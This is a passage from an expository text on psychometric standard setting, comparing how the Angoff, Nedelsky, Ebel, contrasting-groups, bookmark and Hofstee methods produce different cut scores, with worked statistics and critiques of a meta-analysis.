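Linn described an experiment that would measure these effects, adapted from one that Lee Cronbach proposed in 1971 for checking the content of tests. Two panels of comparably qualified judges would set the cut score independently, using the same method and instructions but different, equally competent leaders. The variance between their cut scores would estimate the combined error from the judges and the leader. Linn thought this estimate would still greatly understate the full uncertainty, because the method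 and the way organisers select judges probably matter more.

### How large a ratio chance can produce

Chance alone pushes Jaeger's ratios above 1, and a simple example shows how far. Suppose two methods are equivalent. Over many panels, each would give an average cut of 60, and one panel's result has a standard error of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average gap between two panels is

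2 × 5 / √π ≈ 5.6 points.

A typical pair of cut scores would be 62.8 and 57.2, a ratio of about 1.1, even though the methods don't differ.

A typical ratio of 1.5 would require cuts of roughly 72 and 48. Chance would produce a 24-point gap on average only if each panel's cut had a standard error of about 21 points. But in Jaeger's studies with three or four methods, chance alone would produce a wider gap than it would with two.

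| Panels compared | Average gap between highest and lowest, if the standard error is 5 | Ratio | Standard error needed for a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.10 | 21 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.15 | 14 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 1.19 | 12 |

Even a standard error of 12 is implausibly large if it comes only from the choice of judges. With five judges, it would require their individual cut scores to have a standard deviation of about 26 points. In Cizek's ten-question example, the standard deviation among the judges was 6.9 points before discussion, which would give a panel of five a standard error of about 3. Chance differences among judges can therefore account for some of the excess over 1 in Jaeger's median ratio, but probably not for most of it. (The effect is stronger when the cut scores are low. With an average cut of 30 instead of 60, a standard error of 5 gives two panels a typical ratio of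 1.2.)

The Kansas study allows a more direct check because its panels were large. On the grade 8 reading test, the Nedelsky, Angoff and Ebel panels set cuts of 28, 43 and 48, which have a standard deviation of 10.4 questions. With 25 judges, the standard error of a panel's cut is one-fifth of the standard deviation among the judges' individual cuts. Those individual cuts would need a standard deviation of about 52 questions for chance to regularly produce a spread of 10.4 between panels, but on a 60-question test it can't be much more than 30.

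The three methods' cut scores also fell in the same order on all ten Kansas tests, although each test had its own panels. If the methods were equivalent, the chance that the other nine tests would repeat the order of the first would be one in 6⁹, or about one in ten million. Something other than the random choice of teachers must have caused the consistent order. The method is the obvious explanation, although differences in how the organisers led each method's exercises could have had the same effect.

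### A meta-analysis of 92 comparisons

Bontempo and colleagues tried to settle the question by combining the results of many studies. Their ten studies provided 92 comparisons between Angoff's method and one of five others, all on multiple-choice tests. They converted each gap into an effect size,

Δ = (C − C_A) / S_A,

where C is the other method's cut score, C_A is the Angoff cut score and S_A is the standard deviation among the Angoff judges. If Angoff's method gives a cut of 60, Nedelsky's gives 50 and the Angoff judges have a standard deviation of 8, the effect size is −1.25. A positive effect size means that the other method was stricter than Angoff's.

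They averaged the effect sizes in two ways, giving more weight to the comparisons with less sampling error, which were generally those with larger panels. A fixed-effects analysis assumes that there is one true gap between each method and Angoff's, and that results vary only because different studies drew different judges. A random-effects analysis allows the true gap to vary between comparisons. The table gives both averages with the 95% intervals that Bontempo and colleagues published. The third column is a count from their descriptions of the studies.

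| Method compared with Angoff's | Comparisons | Comparisons in which the same judges used both methods | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline group | 22 | 20 | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.45) | 1.22 (−0.53 to 2.97) |
| Jaeger | 6 | 0 | 1.20 (0.57 to 1.83) | 1.20 (0.57 to 1.84) |
| Ebel | 13 | 3 | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) | 0.21 (−0.45 to 0.88) |
| Contrasting groups | 22 | 20 | 0.01 (−0.19 to 0.20) | −0.03 (−1.50 to 1.44) |
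| Nedelsky | 29 | 4 | −1.33 (−1.52 to −1.15) | −1.23 (−3.61 to 1.15) |
| All | 92 | 47 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | 0.19 (−2.07 to 2.45) |

In the fixed-effects analysis, the borderline group and Jaeger methods gave significantly higher cuts than Angoff's, and Nedelsky's gave significantly lower ones. (Ebel's method was also significantly higher by Bontempo and colleagues' own figures, though they leave it out when they describe the results.) The analysis assumed that only the choice of judges made the gaps vary, which was clearly wrong. Under that assumption, a statistic called Q, which measures how far the comparisons stray from the average for their method, should have been about 87, but it was 347. Bontempo and colleagues separated the studies with fewer than 15 Angoff judges from the rest, but much unexplained variation remained in both groups.

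They therefore turned to the random-effects analysis, in which only Jaeger's method differed significantly from Angoff's and the intervals for all five methods overlapped. They concluded that the variability within each method is at least as large as any difference between methods, so it is impossible to say definitively how the methods compare.

### Problems with the meta-analysis

For four of the five methods, the published intervals in the random-effects column appear to show roughly where the gap in a single new comparison might fall. To judge whether a method is stricter than Angoff's on average, a reader needs to know how uncertain the average is instead. The interval for the borderline group method, for example, is the average plus or minus 1.96 times 0.893, and 0.893 is about the standard deviation of the true gaps across comparisons. An average of 22 comparisons is much less uncertain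 than this standard deviation suggests.

A rough recalculation from the published figures gives an interval of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the borderline group method and −1.7 to −0.8 for Nedelsky's. Neither interval includes zero, so both methods would differ significantly from Angoff's even in the random-effects analysis.

This recalculation treats the 92 comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten studies. Bontempo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own calculation. All six comparisons for Jaeger's method came from one study of two examinations, in which the same panels of five judges went through three sessions. Of the 29 comparisons for Nedelsky's method, the 18 with small Angoff panels had an average effect of only −0.37, so the other 11, which include all ten from Kansas, must have averaged about −1.8. Nedelsky's method was probably more lenient in general,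 but the Kansas comparisons account for much of the difference in the combined results.

The overall average of −0.02 is almost no help in judging whether methods disagree, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. If the borderline group method sets the cut score 10 points above Angoff's and Nedelsky's sets it 10 points below, the average gap is zero, but a board that switched from the borderline group method to Nedelsky's would lower its cut score by 20 points. Gaps can also cancel out within one method. If contrasting groups gives a higher cut score than Angoff's on half the tests and a lower one on the other half, the average can be close to zero even if every board that tried both methods found a large gap.

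The effect sizes are also hard to compare because each gap is divided by the standard deviation among the judges. In Cizek's example, discussion reduced that standard deviation from 6.90 to 4.65. A gap of 5 points would be an effect of 0.72 before the discussion and 1.08 after it, although the same number of people would pass or fail because of the gap. Some of the variation in the effect sizes may therefore come from how closely the Angoff judges agreed.

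"Variability within a method" here means variation in the gap between that method and Angoff's across all the comparisons, not the difference between two panels that use the same method on the same test. The tests differed in subject and length, the organisers gave judges different data, and Bontempo and colleagues had to treat all modified versions of Angoff's method as one method. Differences between panels account for only part of this variation.

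The variation between methods and the variation within them look roughly equal. The five random-effects averages have a standard deviation of about 1.0, while the standard deviation within a method ranges from almost zero for Jaeger's to about 1.2 for Nedelsky's.

Bontempo and colleagues infer at the start of their paper that methods don't systematically give different cut scores, and suggest that organisations can give more weight to convenience when choosing a method. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they acknowledge that the analysis had little statistical power. Such an analysis will often miss a real difference, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists.

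The same judges used both methods in 20 of the 22 comparisons for the borderline group method, so a stricter panel can't explain the higher cut scores. Almost all of these comparisons come from two studies, but the Korean radiology exam is further evidence that panels don't explain the whole gap, since the same six judges set a much higher cut score with Angoff's method than with the other three. The comparisons for Nedelsky's method can't rule out a panel effect, because 25 of the 29 involved different judges.

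### Why more judges don't solve the problem

A simple model shows what follows if both the method and the judges matter. Suppose a board picks one method from those it would accept and gives it to a panel of n judges. The variance of the resulting cut score is

σ_m² + σ_j² / n,

where σ_m is the standard deviation of cut scores across methods and σ_j is the standard deviation among judges who use the same method. The square root of the whole expression is the total standard error. The table takes σ_m as 6 points and σ_j as 8.

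| Number of judges | Standard error from the judges alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 6.1 |

Going from 16 judges to 100 cuts the judges' part of the error by more than half but reduces the total only from about 6.3 to 6.1. The total cannot fall below 6, because all the judges use the same method. An organiser who reports only the middle column will give the impression that the large panel has almost eliminated the uncertainty.

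If the board wants a cut score close to the average of all the methods it would accept, it would do better to split its 16 judges into two panels of eight and give each panel a different method. The variance of the average of the two cuts would be (36 + 64/8) / 2, or 22, so the total standard error would be 4.7, well below the 6.1 from 100 judges using one method.

The model leaves out anything that affects a whole panel at once, such as its leader, a persuasive member or the occupation of its members. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, note that such differences between panels may add error to an Angoff cut score beyond the differences between judges. If panels differ in these ways with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total for 100 judges in one panel rises from 6.1 to 7.3. Like the method term, this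 error doesn't shrink when more judges join the same panel. A researcher who gives each method to only one panel can't separate the two terms, however many judges take part.

### Studies that cross methods with panels

Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the panel by having several panels each use every method, which statisticians call a crossed design. The panels use the methods in different orders, so that practice and fatigue affect each method equally. Ideally, each panel uses a different but equivalent test for each method, so that the judges can't repeat their earlier answers.

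Researchers can estimate the effect of method by averaging the difference between methods over all the panels, and the effect of panel by averaging the difference between panels over all the methods. The remaining variation includes any interaction between method and panel. For example, one method might make a panel of teachers stricter but have no effect on a panel of employers.

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical techniques for dividing error among sources like these. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, applied it to a partly crossed design, in which five judges used both methods on one test. This design can show how much the judges differ and whether some of them react more than others to a change of method, but not how much another panel would have differed, because it includes only one panel.

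In *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, Pitoniak (2002) divided the judges, all accountants, into two panels of eight, balanced as far as possible for sex, experience and similar characteristics. Most of the judges had recently supervised new colleagues, and the questions came from the American licensing exam for accountants. One judge left early in the afternoon.

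Each panel used two fairly new methods in one day. In the direct consensus method, judges consider related questions together and estimate how many a barely qualified candidate would answer correctly. They then discuss the total and try to agree on a cut score. In the item cluster method, judges see how about 20 candidates answered each group of questions and rate each candidate's set of answers on a six-point scale. The cut score comes from the scores of the sets they rate as borderline. The table shows each cut score as a percentage of the questions.

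| | Panel A | Panel B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct consensus | 67% (afternoon, second form) | 74% (morning, first form) | 70% |
| Item cluster | 60% (morning, first form) | 59% (afternoon, second form) | 60% |
| Average | 63% | 67% | |

Cut scores differed by about 11 points on average between methods and by 3 or 4 between panels, so the method mattered more in this study. Direct consensus gave the higher cut score on both panels. Pitoniak estimated that 27% of candidates would pass with the highest of the four cut scores and 48% with the lowest.

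The gap between the methods was 7 points for panel A and 14 for panel B. The panels may have reacted differently to the two methods, but the test form and the time of day could also explain part of panel B's high direct-consensus cut. Both panels used the first form of the test in the morning and the second in the afternoon. On Pitoniak's figures, the first form was slightly easier, with candidates expected to answer about 61% of it correctly and 58% of the second. Two panels are too few to separate these explanations, or to give more than a very rough estimate of how much panels generally differ.

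Other research suggests that how much panels differ depends on the method, though not in a consistent way. Pitoniak describes a 2000 study in which Sireci, Hambleton and others had two panels use both the direct consensus method and Angoff's for a certification exam. The panels' direct-consensus cuts were within one point of each other, while their Angoff cuts were three points apart. Direct consensus was the more consistent method in that study but the less consistent of the two methods in Pitoniak's. In another 2000 study, of the accounting exam, panels using the item cluster method agreed more closely than panels using Angoff's, but Pitoniak warns that differences between the people leading the panels may have contributed to that result.

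Larger versions of these designs would give better answers, but they are expensive. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) say that evidence of stable results across panels or occasions is an important part of the case for a cut score, but that high cost is an obstacle to collecting it.

A board can still roughly check how much panels differ by recruiting only a second leader. With 16 judges, the organiser could randomly split them into two panels of eight and have both use the same method in separate rooms. If the standard deviation among the judges is 8 points, chance alone will put the two cut scores about 3 points apart on average. A gap of 10 points would suggest that the discussions or the leaders had influenced the panels differently. If another method later gave a cut score 10 points from the two panels' average,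 the board would then have little reason to attribute that difference to the method.

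## What makes a method strict or lenient

Nedelsky's method gave the lowest cut score on all ten Kansas tests, a pattern too regular for the random choice of teachers to explain. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules each method uses to turn a judge's opinions into a score. We can isolate the effect of these rules by working out the cut score each method would produce if the judges knew exactly how a borderline examinee would perform. Any difference between those scores would come from the rules alone.

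### Nedelsky's missing probabilities

On a question with four answers, a Nedelsky judge can rule out none, one, two or three of them, so the borderline examinee's estimated chance of success can only be .25, .33, .50 or 1. The judge cannot give a value between .50 and 1, although on many tests most of a borderline examinee's chances fall in that range.

A judge who believes that borderline examinees have a .75 chance of answering correctly has to enter .50 or 1. Suppose that half of borderline examinees would recognise the last wrong answer as wrong and the other half would guess between it and the right one. Their overall chance is .5 × 1 + .5 × .5, or .75. A cautious judge won't cross out an answer that half of them would fail to reject, so the judge leaves two answers and enters .50.

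The table shows the effect on a 40-question test. The cautious judge always takes the next value down, and the other judge takes the nearest value, rounding .75 up.

| Judge's real estimate | Questions | Points on the real estimate | Cautious judge | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| .75 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| .60 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| .40 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
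| Cut score | 40 | 26.5 | 18.3 | 28.3 |

The gap in the scale can raise or lower the cut score. Shepard thought that judges of a minimum competency test, which covers only basic material, might feel that a competent pupil should be able to rule out every wrong answer. Their cut score would then be an unrealistic 100%. If they instead assumed that the pupil would always fail to rule out one wrong answer, it would be a very generous 50%.

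Real judges seem to be cautious, which would explain why the method usually gives low cut scores. The Nedelsky cut scores in Kansas (28 out of 60) and in Andrew and Hecht's study (46%) were both a little under half, as we would expect if a panel usually left two possible answers per question and sometimes three.

The assumption that examinees guess at random probably lowers the cut further. Someone who can't rule out the last wrong answer may still lean towards the right one. If such examinees choose correctly 65% of the time, they will get 26 out of 40 questions right, but the method credits them with 20. (A wrong answer that reflects a common misconception would have the opposite effect.)

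An organiser can't repair these distortions afterwards, because a cautious judge crosses out the same answers whether the real estimate is .55 or .95. Averaging over the panel helps only if the judges happen to split in the right proportion. For a question whose real value is .75, for example, half would have to enter .50 and half would have to enter 1. To recover the missing values, the organiser would have to ask judges for probabilities directly, as Angoff's method does.

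### How well Angoff judges see difficulty

Angoff judges may enter any probability, but they tend to use a narrow part of the scale. In *Rounding in Angoff Ratings*, Wyse (2018) examined the ratings of 42 judges on four panels for medical imaging credentials. The judges had half a day of training but rated the questions only once, without discussion or data on difficulty.

Wyse used the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, to estimate the chance that a candidate exactly at the panel's cut score would answer each question correctly, then compared that chance with the question's average rating. The last column below, which is derived from the two before it, shows how much the average rating typically rose when the modelled chance rose by 10 percentage points.

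| Panel | Judges | Questions | Correlation | Spread of modelled chances divided by spread of ratings | Rise in rating for a 10-point rise in chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 200 | .56 | 2.51 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 12 | 200 | .54 | 2.78 | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 10 | 146 | .65 | 2.61 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 11 | 174 | .77 | 2.05 | 3.8 points |

The judges could roughly tell hard questions from easy ones, but they greatly underestimated the differences, rating hard questions too easy and easy questions too hard. Wyse and Babcock (2019), in *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings*, describe this pull towards the middle as common. In Tavakol and colleagues' study, eight clinical academics at Nottingham rated questions for final-year medical students, also without data on difficulty. Their ratings were off by .14 on average.

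These errors don't show that the cut scores were wrong. Both studies calculated the chances of success for someone at the judges' own cut score, so the overestimates and underestimates must roughly cancel. If all the Nottingham errors had gone in one direction, the cut on a 90-question test would have been off by nearly 13 questions. The studies measure how consistently judges rate easy and hard questions. To find out whether the cut as a whole is too high or too low, a researcher needs other evidence about how borderline examinees perform.

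The pull does move the cut if judges are drawn towards some fixed middle value whatever the borderline examinee can do. Suppose they report

rating = m + k(p − m),

where p is the true chance, m is the middle value and k is the share of the real difference that survives in the ratings. If the borderline examinee's real average score is C, the Angoff cut is m + k(C − m). With m at 50% and k at one half, the results are as follows.

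| Borderline examinee's real score | Angoff cut |
|---|---|
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% |

Panels set low standards too strictly and high standards too leniently. When a panel sets several cut scores on one test, the scores therefore end up too close together, and too few people fall into the levels between them. The same performance standard also becomes too lenient on an easy test, where a borderline examinee would actually score 90%, and too strict on a hard test, where that examinee would score 30%.

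This is hard to correct because nobody knows the value of m. If judges are drawn towards 70% instead of 50%, a real score of 60% becomes a cut score of 65% instead of 55%. The value of k is also uncertain, because the figures in Wyse's study describe differences between questions on the same test, and a panel could misjudge those differences while still getting its average about right.

Gaps in the judges' own knowledge have a more predictable effect, which is to lower their ratings. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them, and found that judges gave significantly lower ratings to the questions they had got wrong. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) warn that having every judge rate every question may lower pass marks, because unfamiliar material can look harder than it is. An organiser could let judges skip questions outside their field, but different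 judges would then rate different parts of the test.

The usual remedy for misjudged difficulty is to show judges how candidates performed, but judges don't always use this information. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, found that judges who could answer a question correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty over the data.

### The effect of yes/no ratings

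Rounding the ratings has little effect on cut scores unless the rounding is very coarse. In Wyse's four panels, about 91% of the ratings already ended in 0 or 5, and rounding all of them to the nearest .05 or .10 hardly changed the cut scores. The yes/no form of Angoff's method rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which can change the cut score much more.

If a borderline examinee's chances of answering ten questions correctly are .95, .90, .85, .80, .75, .70, .65, .60, .55 and .40, the expected score is 7.15. A judge who says yes whenever the chance is above one half says yes nine times, so the cut is 9. If the chances at a much lower performance level are the complements of these (.05 instead of .95, and so on), the expected score is 2.85, but the judge says yes only once, so the cut is 1.

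Yes/no ratings therefore push cuts towards the ends of the scale, while ordinary Angoff ratings pull them towards the middle, so the two versions of the method could err in opposite directions on the same test. Rounding would help to explain why the yes/no method gave the highest cut for the top level, 95%, in the disguised school district described earlier.

In simulations that Wyse cites, rounding to whole numbers could seriously bias the cut score, depending on where the cut lay and how hard the questions were. But Impara and Plake got essentially equal cuts when they compared the two forms in 1997. That can happen when the questions rounded up balance those rounded down, as they tend to when the borderline examinee would score about half.

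Jaeger's method also counts whole questions. If a judge decides that every examinee should be able to answer a question, that question adds a full point to the cut score, even if a borderline examinee would miss it one time in five. This makes the method stricter than Angoff's on questions that most judges consider basic.

### Contrasting groups and the share of masters

The cut from contrasting groups depends on how many of the test takers are masters, meaning people the judges consider qualified. Suppose the masters' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70, the non-masters' scores follow one with an average of 50, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Let q be the share of masters among all the test takers. The odds that someone with a score of x is a master are then

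[q / (1 − q)] × exp[(x − 60) / 5].

The first part is the odds before anyone looks at the score. The second part shows how much more common the score is among masters than among non-masters. It equals 1 at 60, halfway between the two averages. The usual cut is the score at which the odds are even, and solving for it gives

x = 60 − 5 ln[q / (1 − q)].

| Share of masters | Cut score | Failure rate at that cut | Failure rate with a cut of 60 |
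|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.9 | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 60.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 53.1 | 16% | 30% |

The cut score differs by almost 14 points between the first and last rows, although the performance standard is the same and the masters in each group are equally able. A pupil who scores 57 would pass in a school where 80% of pupils are masters but fail in one where half are.

The method is working correctly here. When 80% of the test takers are masters, a cut of 53.1 misclassifies about 11% of the group, while a cut of 60 misclassifies about 16%. The lower cut is right for a board that wants as few mistakes as possible in this group, but not for one that wants the same score to mean the same thing everywhere.

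Livingston and Zieky observed this dependence in schools, using tests of basic reading and mathematics. The contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods gave similar cuts when teachers classified about equal numbers of pupils as masters and non-masters. The contrasting-groups cut changed when the ratio of masters to non-masters changed. The borderline-group cut doesn't directly depend on this ratio, because it comes only from people near the line.

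The Nedelsky and Angoff cuts in the same study varied from school to school and were higher at schools with abler pupils. An abler school presumably has a larger share of masters, which should lower its contrasting-groups cut. The contrasting-groups cut could therefore be higher than the Nedelsky and Angoff cuts at a weaker school but lower than them at an abler one.

This may also explain why the gap between contrasting groups and Angoff's method varied so widely in the meta-analysis by Bontempo and colleagues. They didn't include the share of masters in their analysis, so this remains a guess.

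An organiser can remove the dependence by giving the two groups equal weight whatever their size, which puts the cut at 60 in every row of the table. But equal weighting has a price. If passing an unqualified person is r times as bad as failing a qualified one, the best cut is

x = 60 + 5 ln r − 5 ln[q / (1 − q)].

If 80% of pupils are qualified, this comes to 60 only if r is 4. So an organiser who weights the two groups equally in such a school is acting as if passing an unqualified pupil were four times as bad as failing a qualified one.

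The number 5 in these formulas is the square of the standard deviation divided by the distance between the two averages, or 100/20. If the averages are closer together, the number grows and the share of masters matters more. Suppose masters average 70 and non-masters 65. The number is then 20, and with 80% masters the cut falls to

67.5 − 20 ln 4 = 39.8.

Only about two test takers in a thousand would fail. Something similar probably happened on New Jersey's grade 11 mathematics test, where everyone passed under the contrasting-groups cut in Koffler's study. Koffler used a more elaborate statistical formula, but he was also looking for the score that best separates the groups.

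How judges treat doubtful cases also affects the cut score. Shepard shows that it drifts upwards if judges put marginal people in the lower group instead of dividing them evenly. In the pharmacy example, 36 of the 60 trainees who scored 3 were qualified, as were 40 of the 50 who scored 4. If the supervisors had doubts about 10 of those 36 and 5 of those 40 and called them unqualified, the percentages qualified would fall from 60% to 43% and from 80% to 70%. Reclassifying these 15 of the 200 trainees would raise the pass mark from 3 to 4. Telling judges to leave out doubtful cases doesn't solve the problem, because they may leave out more from one group than from the other.

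### The required chance in the bookmark method

The Rasch model is the earlier formula for the bookmark method with 1.7a set to 1. In this model, a person whose chance of answering a question of difficulty b correctly is P has ability θ = b + ln[P / (1 − P)]. If the bookmark marks a question that the borderline examinee should have an even chance of answering, the logarithm is zero and the cut is at b. If the required chance is two-thirds, the logarithm is ln 2 and the cut is at b + 0.69. The unit is the logit, in which item response theory measures both ability and difficulty. (The figure of 0.708 given earlier comes from rounding two-thirds to .67.)

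On a 60-question test, a difference of 0.69 logits can change the cut score by several questions. Suppose the test has twelve questions at each of five difficulties (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), and the bookmark is at difficulty 0.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if the required chance is 1/2 | Chance of success if the required chance is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | .88 | .94 |
| −1 | .73 | .84 |
| 0 | .50 | .67 |
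| 1 | .27 | .42 |
| 2 | .12 | .21 |
| Cut score out of 60 | 30 | 37 |

The cut rises by seven questions although no judge has moved a bookmark.

If judges were perfect, the required chance of a correct answer wouldn't affect the cut score. A borderline examinee of ability 0 has an even chance on questions of difficulty 0 and a two-thirds chance on questions of difficulty −0.69. Perfect judges would put the bookmark earlier in the booklet when the organiser asked for a two-thirds chance, and the cut would stay at 0. The method becomes too strict if judges take "likely to answer correctly" to mean roughly an even chance and the statisticians then apply two-thirds.

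This gap is the easiest to calculate. If two boards used different required chances, a statistician can put both results on the same basis in a few minutes. But the calculation keeps the bookmarks where they are, and the judges might have placed them elsewhere under the other rule.

### Hofstee's method and the group tested

Hofstee's method ties the cut to the group through the judges' limits on the failure rate. In the earlier example, with cuts from 50 to 70 and failure rates from 5% to 25%, the failure rate on Hofstee's line is 75 minus the cut score. If the scores follow a bell curve with average M and standard deviation 10, the cut c is the solution to

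Φ((c − M) / 10) = (75 − c) / 100.

The table compares the solution for three groups with two simpler policies, a fixed cut of 60 and a fixed failure rate of 15%.

| Group's average score | Hofstee cut | Hofstee failure rate | Failure rate with a cut of 60 | Cut that fails 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52.5 | 22.5% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| 70 | 59.7 | 15.3% | 15.9% | 59.6 |
| 80 | 66.4 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 69.6 |

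When the group's average rises by 10 points, the Hofstee cut rises by about 7. *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* (Burr, Whittle and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same partial adjustment with a harder, an intermediate and an easier test. Across the tests, the Hofstee cut varied less than it would with a fixed failure rate, and the failure rate varied less than it would with a fixed cut.

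Whether the cut score should move with candidates' scores depends on why those scores changed. The cut should rise if the second test was easier, but if the candidates were better prepared, raising it fails people who would have passed the year before with the same knowledge. The method raises the cut in both cases because the distribution of scores looks the same.

Burr and colleagues followed 31 questions, or sets of questions, that a British medical school had used with three to six year groups of about 250 students over seven years. The percentage choosing each correct answer varied little. For an answer that 70% chose, a year group would typically differ from the average by between two and three percentage points. They concluded that successive year groups were about equally able, so a large change in scores probably meant that the test had changed.

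They then tied the pass mark even more closely to the group. In their version, the highest possible pass mark for most modules is the lower of 60% and 20 points below the median score, and judges set no limits on the failure rate. On one module, the median was 78%, so the pass mark could not exceed 58%, and it came out at 52%. Tying the pass mark to the group is reasonable where admissions and teaching are stable. On a licensing exam whose candidates come from new training programmes each year, a weaker group could lower the pass mark when the public most needed protection.

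### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

These calculations explain some of the gaps in the comparison studies. On the Kansas grade 8 reading test, the Angoff panel estimated that a borderline pupil would answer 43 of the 60 questions correctly. If judges with the same pupil in mind had used Nedelsky's method and left two answers standing on every question, their cut would have been 30, close to the actual Nedelsky cut of 28. The contrasting-groups cut of 39 was also below Angoff's, as the formula predicts when most pupils are masters. Most of the Kansas pupils probably were, since 71% reached the highest of the four cuts.

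The same reasoning doesn't explain why Ebel's method gave the highest cut. Its judges can choose any percentage for each box, so the rules themselves don't push the cut up or down. Perhaps judges expect more of a borderline examinee on questions they have just labelled essential. If they raise their estimate from 75% to 95% on 30 such questions, the cut goes up by 6 points. The labels would then have changed the judges' opinions, and an organiser could detect this only by having the same judges make estimates for those questions without the labels.

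Kentucky's results are harder to explain. The contrasting-groups method classed about a quarter of pupils as proficient on average. If the teachers themselves classed a similar share as proficient, the shortage of proficient pupils should have raised the contrasting-groups cut on nearly every test. A consistent increase can't explain why the method was much stricter than the bookmark method in elementary reading but more lenient in elementary arts and humanities.

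In the Korean radiology exam, a pull towards 50% should have lowered an Angoff cut in the 60s, but the judges set their Angoff cut at 71, well above the other three cuts. They could have been drawn towards a higher middle value, but the published cut scores provide no evidence of this.

Koffler found no consistency or pattern in the gaps between the cut scores from the contrasting-groups method and Nedelsky's method. The gaps could still depend on the share of masters and the distance between the groups, because that relationship would not be visible to anyone who compared only the cut scores. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to record both quantities for each test, use them to predict the gap, and check whether the prediction held.

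The Angoff and Nedelsky methods gave higher cut scores at schools with abler pupils. Neither method uses the pupils' scores in its calculation, so the pupils' ability must have affected the judgments or the choice of judges, and no change of formula can remove that effect. Teachers who see strong pupils every day may imagine a stronger borderline pupil. Livingston and Zieky concluded that people should use methods based on the scores of real test takers whenever possible. But a teacher's idea of a master may also rise with the ability of the class, so examinee-centered methods may have the same problem. Judges from several schools would be more likely to have the same pupil in mind if they all worked from one detailed description.

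A predictable gap between cut scores can still do harm. Hambleton defended the differences between methods as predictable, but Shepard replied that a teacher or school board member can't see from the formulas how each method defines mastery, though a measurement expert might.

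## What agreement between methods proves

When two methods give nearly the same cut score, organisers often treat the match as external evidence that the score is sound. *A comparison of two different methods for setting performance standards* (Näsström and Nyström, 2008) expresses the usual view that a cut score is more trustworthy if different procedures lead to similar results. The match is weaker evidence the more easily both methods could have produced the same error.

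### Reproducing a cut score and justifying it

Agreement between methods could support two claims. The first is that the cut score is reliable, meaning that another competent exercise would give about the same number. The second is that it is valid, meaning that people who reach it can do what the performance standard describes. In the disguised school district, the three methods nearly agreed on the cut for Level 3. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl comment in *Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* that such similar results support the cut's reliability rather than its validity.

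The pharmacy example shows how the first claim can be true and the second false. The pharmacy's performance standard covers only routine doses. Suppose the trainers and supervisors all wrongly believe that a qualified assistant must also be able to work out unusual doses for infants. The trainers will imagine a borderline trainee who is too able, and the supervisors will classify some adequate trainees as unqualified. Both pass marks will go up, perhaps to the same number, and a third group with the same belief would probably arrive at that number too. The pass marks are about as likely to match with this misunderstanding as without it, so a match gives the pharmacy no reason to rule it out.

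### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that some point on the score scale represents the performance standard as the board means it, and that each of two methods misses this point with a standard error of 5. (Anyone who doubts that such a point exists can use Linn's target instead, the average result of all the methods they would accept.) If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, then

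standard error of the average cut = 5 √((1 + ρ) / 2),

standard deviation of the gap = 5 √(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the cuts are within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 66% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 100% |

If two methods each have a standard error of 5 points and their errors are independent, averaging their cuts reduces the standard error to about 3.5, though the cuts will typically be about 7 points apart. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the cuts will typically be only about 3 points apart, but their average is hardly more accurate than either cut alone. A board that judged methods by how well they agreed would prefer the second pair, even though its average is less accurate.

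In every row, the squared standard error of the average plus a quarter of the squared standard deviation of the gap equals 25. The smaller the error in the gap, therefore, the larger the error in the average, which nobody can see.

The gap on any one test is also limited evidence of how accurate the average is. If the errors follow a bell curve and have the same known size, the gap is statistically independent of the error in the average. The average of two independent methods still has a standard error of 3.5, whether they agree exactly or end up 12 points apart. In practice, nobody knows the size of the errors in advance, so a small gap does suggest that the methods' separate errors are small, but it doesn't show how large their shared error is.

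Although agreement between two exercises with a lot in common is weak evidence, disagreement between them is stronger evidence. If their errors were independent, a gap of 8 points or more would be unremarkable, because it would occur about a quarter of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a gap that large would occur about once in 90 times, and the board should suspect that the methods themselves differ.

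### Where shared errors come from

Errors in two methods can correlate because the same judges use both and bring the same idea of the borderline examinee to each. Both methods may also use the same description of the performance standard, which may be vague or wrong. Shared feedback can also correlate the errors, since judges who see the same failure rate may adjust both cut scores until the rate seems acceptable.

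In Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's study of a licensing exam, the judges worked out together what a minimally competent candidate could do before they used the yes/no Angoff and bookmark methods. After the first round of each method, they saw their own cut score, the panel's cut score, the difficulty of every question and the likely pass rate. If the two methods' cut scores had matched, the board would have learned little more than that its judges were consistent.

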